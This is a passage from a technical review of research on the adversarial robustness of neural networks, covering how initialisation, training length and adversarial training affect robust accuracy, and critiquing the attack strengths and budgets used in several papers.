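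Large starting weights plausibly have a lasting effect on these graphs because training leaves some first-layer weights unchanged. A first-layer weight gets a gradient from the training loss only if its feature occurs in or near a labelled node, and many features are rare. Without weight decay, the other weights keep their random values, as in the theory of Melamed and colleagues. An attacker who adds an edge can bring their features into a node's average, and the untrained weights then affect the prediction. Ennadir and colleagues did not test this explanation.

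### Other graph networks

Ennadir and colleagues also compared orthogonal, uniform, Kaiming (He) and Xavier initialisation on other networks. A graph isomorphism network on Cora had similar clean accuracy under all four schemes, but the differences in accuracy widened as the PGD budget grew.

The comparison was repeated on two graph networks designed to resist attacks, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard. RGCN represents hidden features as normal distributions, which is meant to absorb the effect of an attack. GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common. The differences between initialisation schemes were small on the Cora dataset and clearer on CiteSeer and ACM.

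The researchers reused the earlier attacks without adapting them to the defences. An attack that is not adapted to the Jaccard filter can waste part of its budget on edges that the filter then deletes. The measured gaps between schemes may therefore change under an adaptive attack.

### The 60-point gap on MNIST

The largest reported effect comes from the only experiment outside graphs, in which Ennadir and colleagues trained a deep network on MNIST with the same four initialisation schemes. Clean accuracy was similar across the schemes, but under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the best scheme's accuracy was about 60 percentage points higher than the worst scheme's. This is larger than the "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract.

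Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the best scheme must have kept an accuracy of at least about 60%. The gap is only as reliable as this measured accuracy, which is an upper limit on the scheme's true robust accuracy.

The attack took 100 steps of size 0.1 for every scheme. The researchers fixed these settings to make the comparison fair, and observed that 100 steps were enough for the attack to converge. But an attack with fixed settings can be strong against one network and weak against another. An attack can also converge, meaning that the loss stops rising, without finding the worst perturbation.

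The step size was also 0.1, the same as the budget at which the gap appears. If the attack uses an l-infinity budget and starts from the original image, each pixel can only differ from its original value by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 after any step. This may be enough when the network is nearly linear within the budget, because the worst perturbation is then at a corner of the allowed range. When the network is more curved, the attack can jump back and forth over better solutions. At a budget of 0.4, the same step would be a quarter of the budget, which is more usual.

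Ennadir and colleagues do not state which norm the attack used, but l-infinity is more likely than l2, given the size of the effect. An l2 budget of 0.1 would be tiny, since a typical MNIST image has an l2 norm of about 9, while an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows an l2 change of up to 2.8. If the attack did use l-infinity, the experiment has a different threat model from the theorem it is meant to support, because their theorem for deep networks uses the l2 norm.

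They do not report whether the attack used restarts either. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) tested restarts on an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Combining 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. A drop of about four points is small compared with 60, but restarts can matter more when the gradients are less informative.

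The range of the uniform distribution is also missing. If it was −1 to 1, the smallest range in the graph experiments, its standard deviation was 11 times that of He initialisation for a layer with 784 inputs. The comparison could then include a scheme that nobody would normally choose for this network.

Ennadir and colleagues published no results under AutoAttack or under an attack adapted to each trained network. A stronger attack might leave most of the gap between initialisation schemes in place, or it might reduce accuracy to nearly zero for every scheme. Gradient masking could create a false gap, but it does not fit every result. If larger initial weights produce larger logits, masking should make those networks look more robust, but in the graph experiments they looked less robust. The direction of the effect on graphs is therefore more credible than the size of the gap on MNIST.

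### How much robust accuracy varies between seeds

A gap between two schemes also has to be large compared with the spread between seeds. Ennadir and colleagues averaged ten runs but reported no error bars. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of s points across seeds, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.45s. A 5-point gap is at least two standard errors if s is below about 5.6 points. A 60-point gap is more than two standard errors for any possible value of s, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain it.

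Several papers on adversarial training report the spread between repeated runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) covers plain adversarial training and a modified version called ADR. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) covers two versions of the SNAP method. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) uses CIFAR-100-LT, in which some classes have far more images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that can change only a few parts of an image. The table gives their results in percentages and percentage points.

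| Training | Attack | Runs | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.6 | 0.18 |
| ADR, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 54.91 | 0.13 |
| SNAP with PGD training, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, budget 0.03 | 4 | 43.1 | 0.61 |
| SNAP with FreeAdv training, CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, budget 0.03 | 4 | 39.2 | 0.74 |
| Self-distillation, CIFAR-100-LT | PGD | 5 | 22.31 | 0.15 |
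| Four methods for sparse attacks | A sparse version of AutoAttack | 3 each | 61.2 to 65.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The standard deviations are all below one point. In a similar comparison, *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) shows nearly the same accuracy curves for different initialisation seeds of a large image classifier. *RobustBench* (2020) reports very small fluctuations when AutoAttack runs with four different seeds on the same trained networks, so the attack's own randomness adds little variation.

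For adversarially trained image classifiers like those in the table, a new random draw from the same scheme barely changes robust accuracy. The gaps Ennadir and colleagues claim between schemes are many times larger, but they used ordinary training, mostly on small graphs. Robust accuracy could vary more between seeds in those experiments.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a far larger spread for certified robustness, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds and a difference of 83 points between the best and worst. Picard found in 2021 that the clean accuracy of an ImageNet classifier had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across 50 seeds. If robust accuracy under attack varied as much as these certificates, a 15-point gap between two ten-run averages would be little more than one standard error.

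Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, so some of this spread may come from how easily the method can prove each network robust rather than from how robust it is. Seeds that did well on one set of test inputs also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% in two comparisons, so the differences were not simply accidents of the test set. For clean accuracy, a 2023 study by Jordan had found a correlation of only 3.1%.

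### Independent tests of scale and scheme

No one seems to have published a replication or critique of the experiments by Ennadir and colleagues, and their paper had only three citations in Scopus in August 2026.

Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights made three-layer networks harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations. This is the closest independent evidence on initialisation scale, and it supports the direction of the effect in a setting where that effect has a clear explanation. The result may not hold for graph attacks, in which the attacker changes edges.

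Evidence on initialisation schemes is weaker. Zhu and colleagues compared several, but only under random perturbations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) concludes that starting weights can determine whether adversarial training works at large perturbation budgets, but it recommends starting from a network already robust to smaller perturbations, not from another random scheme.

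The arrangement of the starting weights can matter as well as their scale. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes an attack that rearranges the entries of the starting weight matrices before training. The attack preserves the mean and variance of the entries, but clean accuracy falls from over 98% to at most 50% on MNIST, and from over 90% to around 50% on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. These results show that two starts with the same distribution of weights can train very differently, but they measure clean accuracy rather than robustness, and a random draw is very unlikely to produce such an arrangement.

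### Robust subnetworks in random networks

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, compared four initialisation schemes in a setting where the starting weights cannot fade, because training never changes them. They gave every weight in a random network a score, kept the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Training adjusted only the scores. The problem is a form of adversarial training:

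**min over m of the sum over examples of [ max over δ of L(f(m ⊙ θ, x + δ), y) ]**

Here m is a mask of zeros and ones, with at most k ones, and ⊙ multiplies it entry by entry with the weights θ, which keep their random values. On CIFAR-10, the search ran for 160 epochs against a seven-step PGD attack.

Fu and colleagues describe the resulting subnetworks as robust "without any model training". The weights are untrained, but the search for the subnetwork is training in every other sense, and it can store a lot of information in the mask. In a layer with a million weights, there are about 2⁴⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep a tenth of them. The result therefore does not mean that random networks are robust before they have seen any data.

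The subnetworks were almost as robust as networks given ordinary adversarial training. A subnetwork with 20% of the weights of a ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, had a robust accuracy of about 48.1% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 50.2% for the full network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 42.55% and 46.39%. A subnetwork with only 5% of the weights reached 45.75%.

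Some of the AutoAttack results need checking. When the perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, the reported accuracy of one subnetwork fell only from 43.91% to 43.67%, and that of the full ResNet18 fell by about five percentage points. Such small drops are unusual when the budget is 50% larger.

Networks initialised with each of the four schemes contained robust subnetworks, but those found with Signed Kaiming Constant were the most robust. This scheme gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign. Averaged over three seeds, its subnetworks were more robust than those from Kaiming normal, Kaiming uniform and Xavier normal for every share of weights kept. They also had the highest clean accuracy, and the schemes ranked in broadly the same order on both measures. Signed Kaiming Constant therefore seems to have made the search for subnetworks more successful overall,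 rather than improving robustness separately.

Fu and colleagues then trained the subnetworks' weights adversarially. When they kept 1% to 20% of the weights, the subnetworks that started from their original values were usually the most robust. At 5% to 20%, subnetworks that started from fresh random values were no more robust than those whose weights had never changed. The starting weights therefore still mattered after adversarial training. But the search had used the training data to choose which weights to keep, so the kept weights were no longer an ordinary random draw and in this respect resemble pretrained weights.

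Subnetworks found in untrained, randomly initialised networks were more robust than those found in networks trained on unaltered images, but less robust than those found in adversarially trained networks.

The experiments also show that attacks can transfer poorly between networks with different seeds. The subnetwork with 20% of the weights had a robust accuracy of about 48% when the attack used its own gradients, but 68% when the perturbations came from a subnetwork of the same size with a different seed. Ennadir and colleagues do not state whether they designed the edge changes separately for each initialisation, so poor transfer could account for some of the gaps they report.

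## Experiments that prolong ordinary training

The two main experiments on training length suggest opposite effects. Ennadir and colleagues attacked graph networks after every epoch and found that robust accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while clean accuracy levelled off. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained image classifiers for much longer and found that robust accuracy rose long after clean accuracy had levelled off. Both teams trained their models only on unaltered inputs.

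### Graph networks attacked after every epoch

Ennadir and colleagues measured accuracy on the test nodes of the Cora and CiteSeer citation graphs after each training epoch, with and without an attack. Clean accuracy rose to a plateau. Accuracy under attack also rose, but began to fall when clean accuracy was already close to its final level. They suggest stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks, which would reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

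Anyone who follows this advice has to attack held-out nodes during training to find the peak. Ennadir and colleagues drew their curves from the test nodes. Using those nodes both to choose the stopping point and to report accuracy would overstate the benefit.

The paper interprets the fall in accuracy as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem does not predict when accuracy peaks or how far it falls afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the network keeps learning weaker patterns late in training, which an attacker can disrupt more easily. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

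Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so a fall and a rise need different checks. If the measured value falls from 60% to 50%, the final network's true robust accuracy is at most 50%, but the peak needs checking because a better attack might have lowered it to 50% too. If the value rises from 10% to 60%, the final network needs checking because the attack may have stopped working. Ennadir and colleagues do not say which attack produced their curves, so it is hard to judge how reliable the peak is.

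### A late rise in image classifiers

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic. Test accuracy stayed low long after training accuracy was nearly perfect, then rose. Most image classifiers show no such delay on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues tested for this delay on adversarial versions of those images, which they generated with PGD throughout training.

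They found a late rise in robust accuracy, which they named delayed robustness, in several settings:

- fully connected networks on MNIST
- convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes
- a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs
- a small GPT-style language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays

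In the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost equalled clean accuracy after 200,000. A four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, also began to improve at about 10,000 steps, which is 2,000 epochs with batches of 200 images.

The graph networks trained for only 300 epochs, which is 300 updates if they processed the whole graph in each update, as such networks usually do. The two experiments therefore cover different stages of training, though step counts are not strictly comparable between networks with different optimisers and learning rates. A network could lose robustness after a few hundred updates and regain it after tens of thousands, but neither team tested this. The threat models also differ, since one attacker edits the edges of a graph and the other changes pixel values.

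### Linear regions and local complexity

Humayun and colleagues explain the late rise by the geometry of ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit switches on or off where its weighted sum, including its bias, is zero. These switching boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region, the same units are active everywhere, so the network computes one linear function plus a constant:

**f(x) = Ax + b**

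A and b change from region to region. To estimate how densely the boundaries are packed around an image, the researchers count those that pass close to it:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another. Along each, mark the two points at distance r from the image, usually with r = 0.005. This gives 50 points.
2. Pass the points through the first layer. Count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others, since the boundary of each such unit cuts through the neighbourhood.
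3. Treat the layer's outputs as the points for the next layer, and count again.
4. Add up the counts from all the layers.

The result is the local complexity. Averaged over many images, it typically fell soon after the start of training, rose until the network fitted the training data, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the late rise in accuracy.

During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. They observed it with SplineCam, a tool that computes the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice through the input space. In one MNIST network after about 95,000 steps, two areas near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two areas of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

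The proposed link to robustness is that the network becomes smoother around each training image, with its sharp changes concentrated at the decision boundary. An attacker then has to alter the image more to change the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of why the boundaries migrate, or why this happens so late.

A network can have low local complexity and still not be robust. The linear classifier at the start of this report has no switching boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, yet an attacker can reverse its decision with tiny changes to the input. Within a linear region, robustness depends on how steep the function is relative to the margin, and local complexity doesn't measure steepness or margin.

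The measured neighbourhood is also much smaller than the region open to an attacker. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l-infinity budget of 0.03 allows an l2 change of up to 1.66, about 330 times the usual radius of 0.005. A network can be linear within the small neighbourhood and highly curved further out. Humayun and colleagues saw similar trends at larger radii in other tests. However, each layer distorts the neighbourhood, so their estimate becomes less reliable in deep networks as the radius grows.

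### How strong the attack was

The attack was PGD with a step size of 0.0156 and l-infinity budgets from 0.03 to 0.20. It ran for 100 steps on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. Ten steps can move a coordinate by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts at the original image cannot reach the edge of the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20. The projection would never take effect at either budget, so the two attacks would be identical.

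A random start helps only partly, and Humayun and colleagues do not state whether they used one. Ten steps can move a coordinate by at most 0.156. With a budget of 0.20, the allowed range for each coordinate is 0.40 wide, so only 39% of random starting values are within reach of a given edge. Ten steps can cross the whole range at budgets of 0.03 and 0.06, but not at 0.10 or above. Robust accuracy at the larger budgets could therefore be too high at every stage of training. This limit does not by itself explain a late rise in robust accuracy, because the attack's reach stayed the same throughout.

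Logit growth could explain such a rise by making PGD's gradients useless. Humayun and colleagues used weight decay, which limits this growth, only on MNIST. The MNIST results are more credible because of the weight decay and because the attack took 100 steps.

The ResNet18 result is surprising enough to need a stronger test. If ordinary training for 200,000 steps brought robust accuracy close to clean accuracy at a budget of about 0.031, the resulting model would probably outperform the adversarially trained ResNet18 of Fu and colleagues. Humayun and colleagues do not specify the budget for this comparison or state whether their pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On a wider scale, the same budget would be a smaller perturbation.

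They did run AutoAttack in one experiment, and robust accuracy rose there too. However, it rose during delayed generalisation, when clean accuracy was also increasing. Higher clean accuracy can itself raise robust accuracy, because the network has more correct answers that can survive an attack. The experiment therefore does not show whether robustness under AutoAttack improves after clean accuracy has settled.

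### Batch normalisation and other settings

None of the networks that showed delayed robustness in these experiments used batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean of the unit's weighted sum, divides by the batch standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation after every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network, local complexity was higher, its first fall disappeared, and robust accuracy no longer rose late in training.

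They argue that batch normalisation keeps the switching boundaries close to the data. Subtracting the average makes a unit's sum zero at the centre of the batch, so before the learned shift is added, the unit's boundary passes through the middle of the data. This fits their theory, but it could also fit an explanation based on logit growth. Growing weights in any layer can enlarge the logits of a network without batch normalisation, whereas multiplying all the weights of a normalised layer by a constant leaves its output unchanged, so the logits have fewer ways to grow.

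When the researchers trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, which the standard architecture includes, they found that the late rise in robustness was absent or much delayed. Whatever the cause, this limits the scope of delayed robustness. The table shows how other changes affected the timing of the rise.

| Change | Network and data | Late rise in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
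| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
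| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |

In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay slowly removes random starting weights whose effect does not show up in clean accuracy, which would also improve robustness late in training. The table is evidence against this explanation, because stronger weight decay should then make the improvement come earlier, but it comes later. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since Humayun and colleagues also report that weight decay can hasten or delay region migration, depending on its strength.

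### Large starting weights delay both kinds of accuracy

In one experiment, Humayun and colleagues changed the starting weights as well as the length of training. They multiplied all the starting weights of a four-layer MNIST network by eight, a method that Liu and colleagues had used in 2022 to produce grokking. If the network has four weight matrices and no biases, this multiplies its initial output by 8⁴, or 4,096.

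Clean and robust accuracy both rose late in this network's training. The initial fall in local complexity did not occur. Robust accuracy also peaked repeatedly, and at each peak the switching boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary.

Here the starting weights affected when the network became robust, so the robustness gaps Ennadir and colleagues measured between starting scales after 300 epochs could partly be differences in timing. The repeated peaks also make it harder to compare networks at a single step, because two networks with the same long-run average robustness can differ at any given step.

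### GrokAlign

In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tried to explain late robustness by the direction in which a network's output changes most, which local complexity does not measure. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2024 paper.

Their theory uses the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a ReLU network, this is the matrix A of the region that contains x. They call a network Jacobian-aligned at x if every row of J(x) is a multiple of x itself:

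**J(x) = cxᵀ**

To see why this helps, suppose the Jacobian has the form cvᵀ for some vector v, the region's constant b is zero, and the largest entry of c belongs to the correct class. For a perturbation δ, the output is then c multiplied by the number v · (x + δ). The order of the classes stays the same as long as this number is positive. An l2 attacker who stays in the region must therefore move the input by at least

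**v · x / ‖v‖ = ‖x‖ × cos(angle between v and x)**

This distance is greatest when v points in the same direction as x. For an MNIST image of length 9, it is 9 if the two are aligned and 2.7 if their cosine similarity is 0.3.

The calculation holds only while the perturbed input stays in the same linear region. Alignment gives the best linear function around a point but does not determine how far that function extends, and the regions cannot be large enough to protect every image this way. For example, two images of length 9 at right angles to each other are 12.7 apart. If they belong to different classes, a network cannot keep both predictions fixed within a distance of 9.

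Walker and colleagues also prove that, if the Jacobian's size is limited and there is no constant term, the Jacobian is aligned at every training point when the loss is at its minimum. The proof assumes that the Jacobian at each training point can be optimised independently, but in a real network the same weights determine all of them. A real network may therefore be unable to reach this minimum.

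GrokAlign, the training method they derive from this, adds a penalty to the loss:

**L + λ × average of ‖J(x)‖ over the training inputs**

Here ‖J(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J(x). The penalty limits the network's steepness directly, while weight decay does so only through the size of the weights. On MNIST networks with enlarged starting weights and a cross-entropy loss, GrokAlign reduced the steps needed to reach 85% clean accuracy by a factor of about 7.6.

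The researchers first tested robustness on artificial data with 40,000 coordinates, where the product of the first two determined the label and the rest were noise. With weight decay, the network learned to classify new examples and only later became robust. With GrokAlign, it became robust much sooner. The researchers measured robustness by adding random noise to the irrelevant coordinates, not by using an adversarial attack.

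### A network that became less robust

The second test used AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network with six convolutional and two linear layers on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, which is 9,000 epochs at their batch size of 256.

In ordinary training with weight decay alone, this network's Jacobians did not become aligned, and its robust accuracy kept declining well beyond the 10,000 steps at which the late rise began in the earlier experiments. With GrokAlign, alignment and robust accuracy both improved.

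This is the clearest counterexample to the claim in the 2024 paper's title that deep networks "always grok", at least for robustness. Walker and colleagues also used far fewer training images, a squared-error loss, weight decay and no biases, so their result does not show that a weak attack caused the earlier one. In the 2024 experiments on MNIST, robustness came later with fewer training images or more weight decay, so this network might have improved after more than 36,000 steps.

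GrokAlign shows that a network of this kind can become more robust to AutoAttack without training on adversarial examples, given a suitable change to the objective. Its penalty discourages sensitivity to the input at every step, so the improvement is unsurprising and is not evidence that long training alone produces robustness.

### Massive activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cause for region migration. A massive activation is a value inside a network that is orders of magnitude larger than those around it. Researchers first studied massive activations in large language models, where a layer's output typically contains fewer than ten. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, with values of around 15,000 in a ResNet18.

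A very large value can hold a unit on one side of its switching boundary. If a unit has weights w and bias b, the distance from its input h to the boundary is

**|w · h + b| / ‖w‖**

Suppose w has length 1, b is zero, and the weight on one coordinate is 0.1. If that coordinate is 1,000, it contributes 100 to the sum. If the remaining coordinates have a combined length of 5, they can change the sum by at most 5, so the boundary is at least 95 away. Without the massive activation, the boundary would be at most 5 away.

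In networks with residual connections, each layer adds its output to its input, so a massive activation that appears early can persist through the later layers. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that if this activation is large enough, no boundary in the network passes near the input, provided that every unit in every layer gives the activation's coordinate enough weight. The activation size required can grow exponentially with depth. If the spectral norm of each weight matrix is 1, the required distance doubles at every layer and is 2,048 times as large by the twelfth. The theorem does not cover attention or normalisation layers, which transformers rely on.

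Massive activations cannot be the only cause of delayed robustness. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections from an MNIST network, massive activations appeared in the first layer but faded in later ones. The convolutional and fully connected networks of Humayun and colleagues apparently had no residual connections, yet their robustness still rose late in training.

To test whether the trained networks depend on massive activations, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and repeated the attack. They compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. In the table, ViT Tiny is a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images, GPT is a character-level model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M is a language model with 160 million parameters. Consistency is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under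 attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
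| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency in all three networks, as the theory predicts. But it also lowered clean accuracy, by more than half in the GPT. The random control is too mild to rule out general damage to the network as the explanation, because zeroing a few ordinary values barely alters it. A more informative control would reduce clean accuracy by the same amount in some other way, to test whether consistency falls as far.

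### Late robustness under AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues also addressed the main weakness of the 2024 experiments by replacing PGD with AutoAttack. They found that robust accuracy rose during training as massive activations grew and local complexity fell. This happened in a fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and the GPT. Layer normalisation in the transformers did not prevent the effect.

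On images, this makes gradient masking a less likely explanation than it was for the PGD results. On MNIST, logit growth is also an unlikely explanation because the network was trained with squared error, which does not keep falling as logits grow.

However, the version of AutoAttack was weaker than the standard one. Its gradient-based attacks ran for ten steps with five restarts. Auto-PGD normally takes 100 steps, and ten leave it little time to reduce its step size. Square Attack used 2,000 queries instead of up to 5,000.

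The budgets were also small. On MNIST, Fahradyan and colleagues used 0.03, a tenth of the usual 0.3. For the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, they used 0.0025, less than a twelfth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.031. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0025 is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

The vision transformer in the table was fragile even at this scale. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed its consistency, because a prediction that stays correct under attack is also unchanged. If the table uses the same budget as the training curves, the network still classified at most 39.84% of images correctly after a perturbation of 0.0025. Robustness may still have risen late in training, but the finished network was far from robust by the usual standard.

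For the language models, the attack altered token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. The budget was 0.01 for the GPT and 0.001 for the Pythia models. Such attacks have no standard budget, and whether a given budget is large or small depends on the typical size of an embedding's coordinates. Fahradyan and colleagues did not use Square Attack on these models, so all the attacks on them relied on gradients.

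The researchers tested saved versions of Pythia from different points in pretraining. In Pythia 1.4B, robust accuracy rose as massive activations appeared and local complexity fell, and other Pythia models showed the same trend. The delay was much less clear than in the small networks, which the researchers attribute to the far larger training set. These results support the claim that robustness to small embedding changes grows during pretraining more strongly than the claim that it arrives after ordinary accuracy has settled. Robust accuracy also remained low in Pythia 160M. It was at most 6.64%, because only that share of predictions stayed the same under attack.

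Late gains in robustness therefore have some support under AutoAttack, but only at small budgets and with a shortened version of the attack. None of these experiments repeats the ResNet18 result with standard AutoAttack at a budget near 0.03. In the closest test, Walker and colleagues used about half that budget on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy declined under weight decay alone.

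## Experiments that prolong adversarial training

Extra epochs have a more consistent effect in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When the training images are fixed, robust accuracy on test data usually peaks partway through training and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

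### The fall after the peak

The main experiment trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop but fell to 48.6% by the end. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the decline.

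The table shows their results for training against PGD, converted from error rates to robust accuracy. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Peak (%) | Final (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | l2 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
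| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | l2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet figures are the least reliable. Rice and colleagues further trained networks that another team had released. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points in the l-infinity case and 23.1 in the l2 case, so these networks were getting worse in general. Robust accuracy fluctuated widely between epochs, and the paper gives three different values for the l2 budget.

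The bounds of Ennadir and colleagues cannot explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it rises on training images. The bounds grow with every epoch, so the fall on test images may seem to confirm them, but they limit how far an attacker can move the output for any input, whether or not the network trained on it.

### Early stopping

The obvious response is to keep the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues showed that this matched most of the improvements reported for newer training methods by 2020. Their main example was TRADES, a 2019 method that adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predicted probabilities. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best epoch, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack.

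The original comparison favoured TRADES because its public code stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate first dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Choosing the best epoch on the test set overstates robust accuracy, but the bias was small in Rice and colleagues' experiment. They held out 1,000 training images and chose the stopping point by robust accuracy on those. A ResNet18 chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set.

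Early stopping is now part of the baseline that later methods have improved on. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, used early stopping in every run and still raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.2% to 50.0% under AutoAttack by changing the weight decay. The 2020 finding remains a good reason to distrust any comparison where only one method stops early.

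### Learning rates and network width

The fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 began soon after the learning rate dropped, so Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, including a cosine curve and a gradual reduction over 500 epochs. Robust overfitting occurred with all four, and none reached as high a peak as the schedule with sudden drops.

The low learning rate seems to matter more than the drop. On SVHN, training started at 0.01, the rate that the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after 100 epochs, and robust overfitting began before any drop. In the l2 runs, robust accuracy started to fall after the ninth epoch. A low rate may let the network fit individual adversarial examples, while larger steps would keep disrupting that fit.

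Wider networks, like longer training, can fit the training data more closely, but width and training time had different effects. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a residual network and found that the widest ones had higher robust accuracy, both at the peak and at the end of training. Robust accuracy still fell between those two points at every width, so having too many weights does not sufficiently explain the fall.

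### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes robust overfitting to the network relying less on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise the logit for cars. Early in training, the loss is large and such features reduce it. Later, the network can reduce the loss further by relying on features specific to one class, even though the shared ones would still help on new images.

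To test this, the researchers measured how similar the evidence for different classes was. In the last layer, the logit for class i is a sum of contributions, each the product of a feature's value and its weight for that class. The measurement has three steps:

1. Attack the test images of each class and record the contributions to the correct logit.
2. Average these over the class to get one vector per class.
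3. Compute the cosine similarity between every two classes and add up the positive values.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum score is 90. The table shows the scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at three l-infinity budgets, with robust accuracy in brackets.

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
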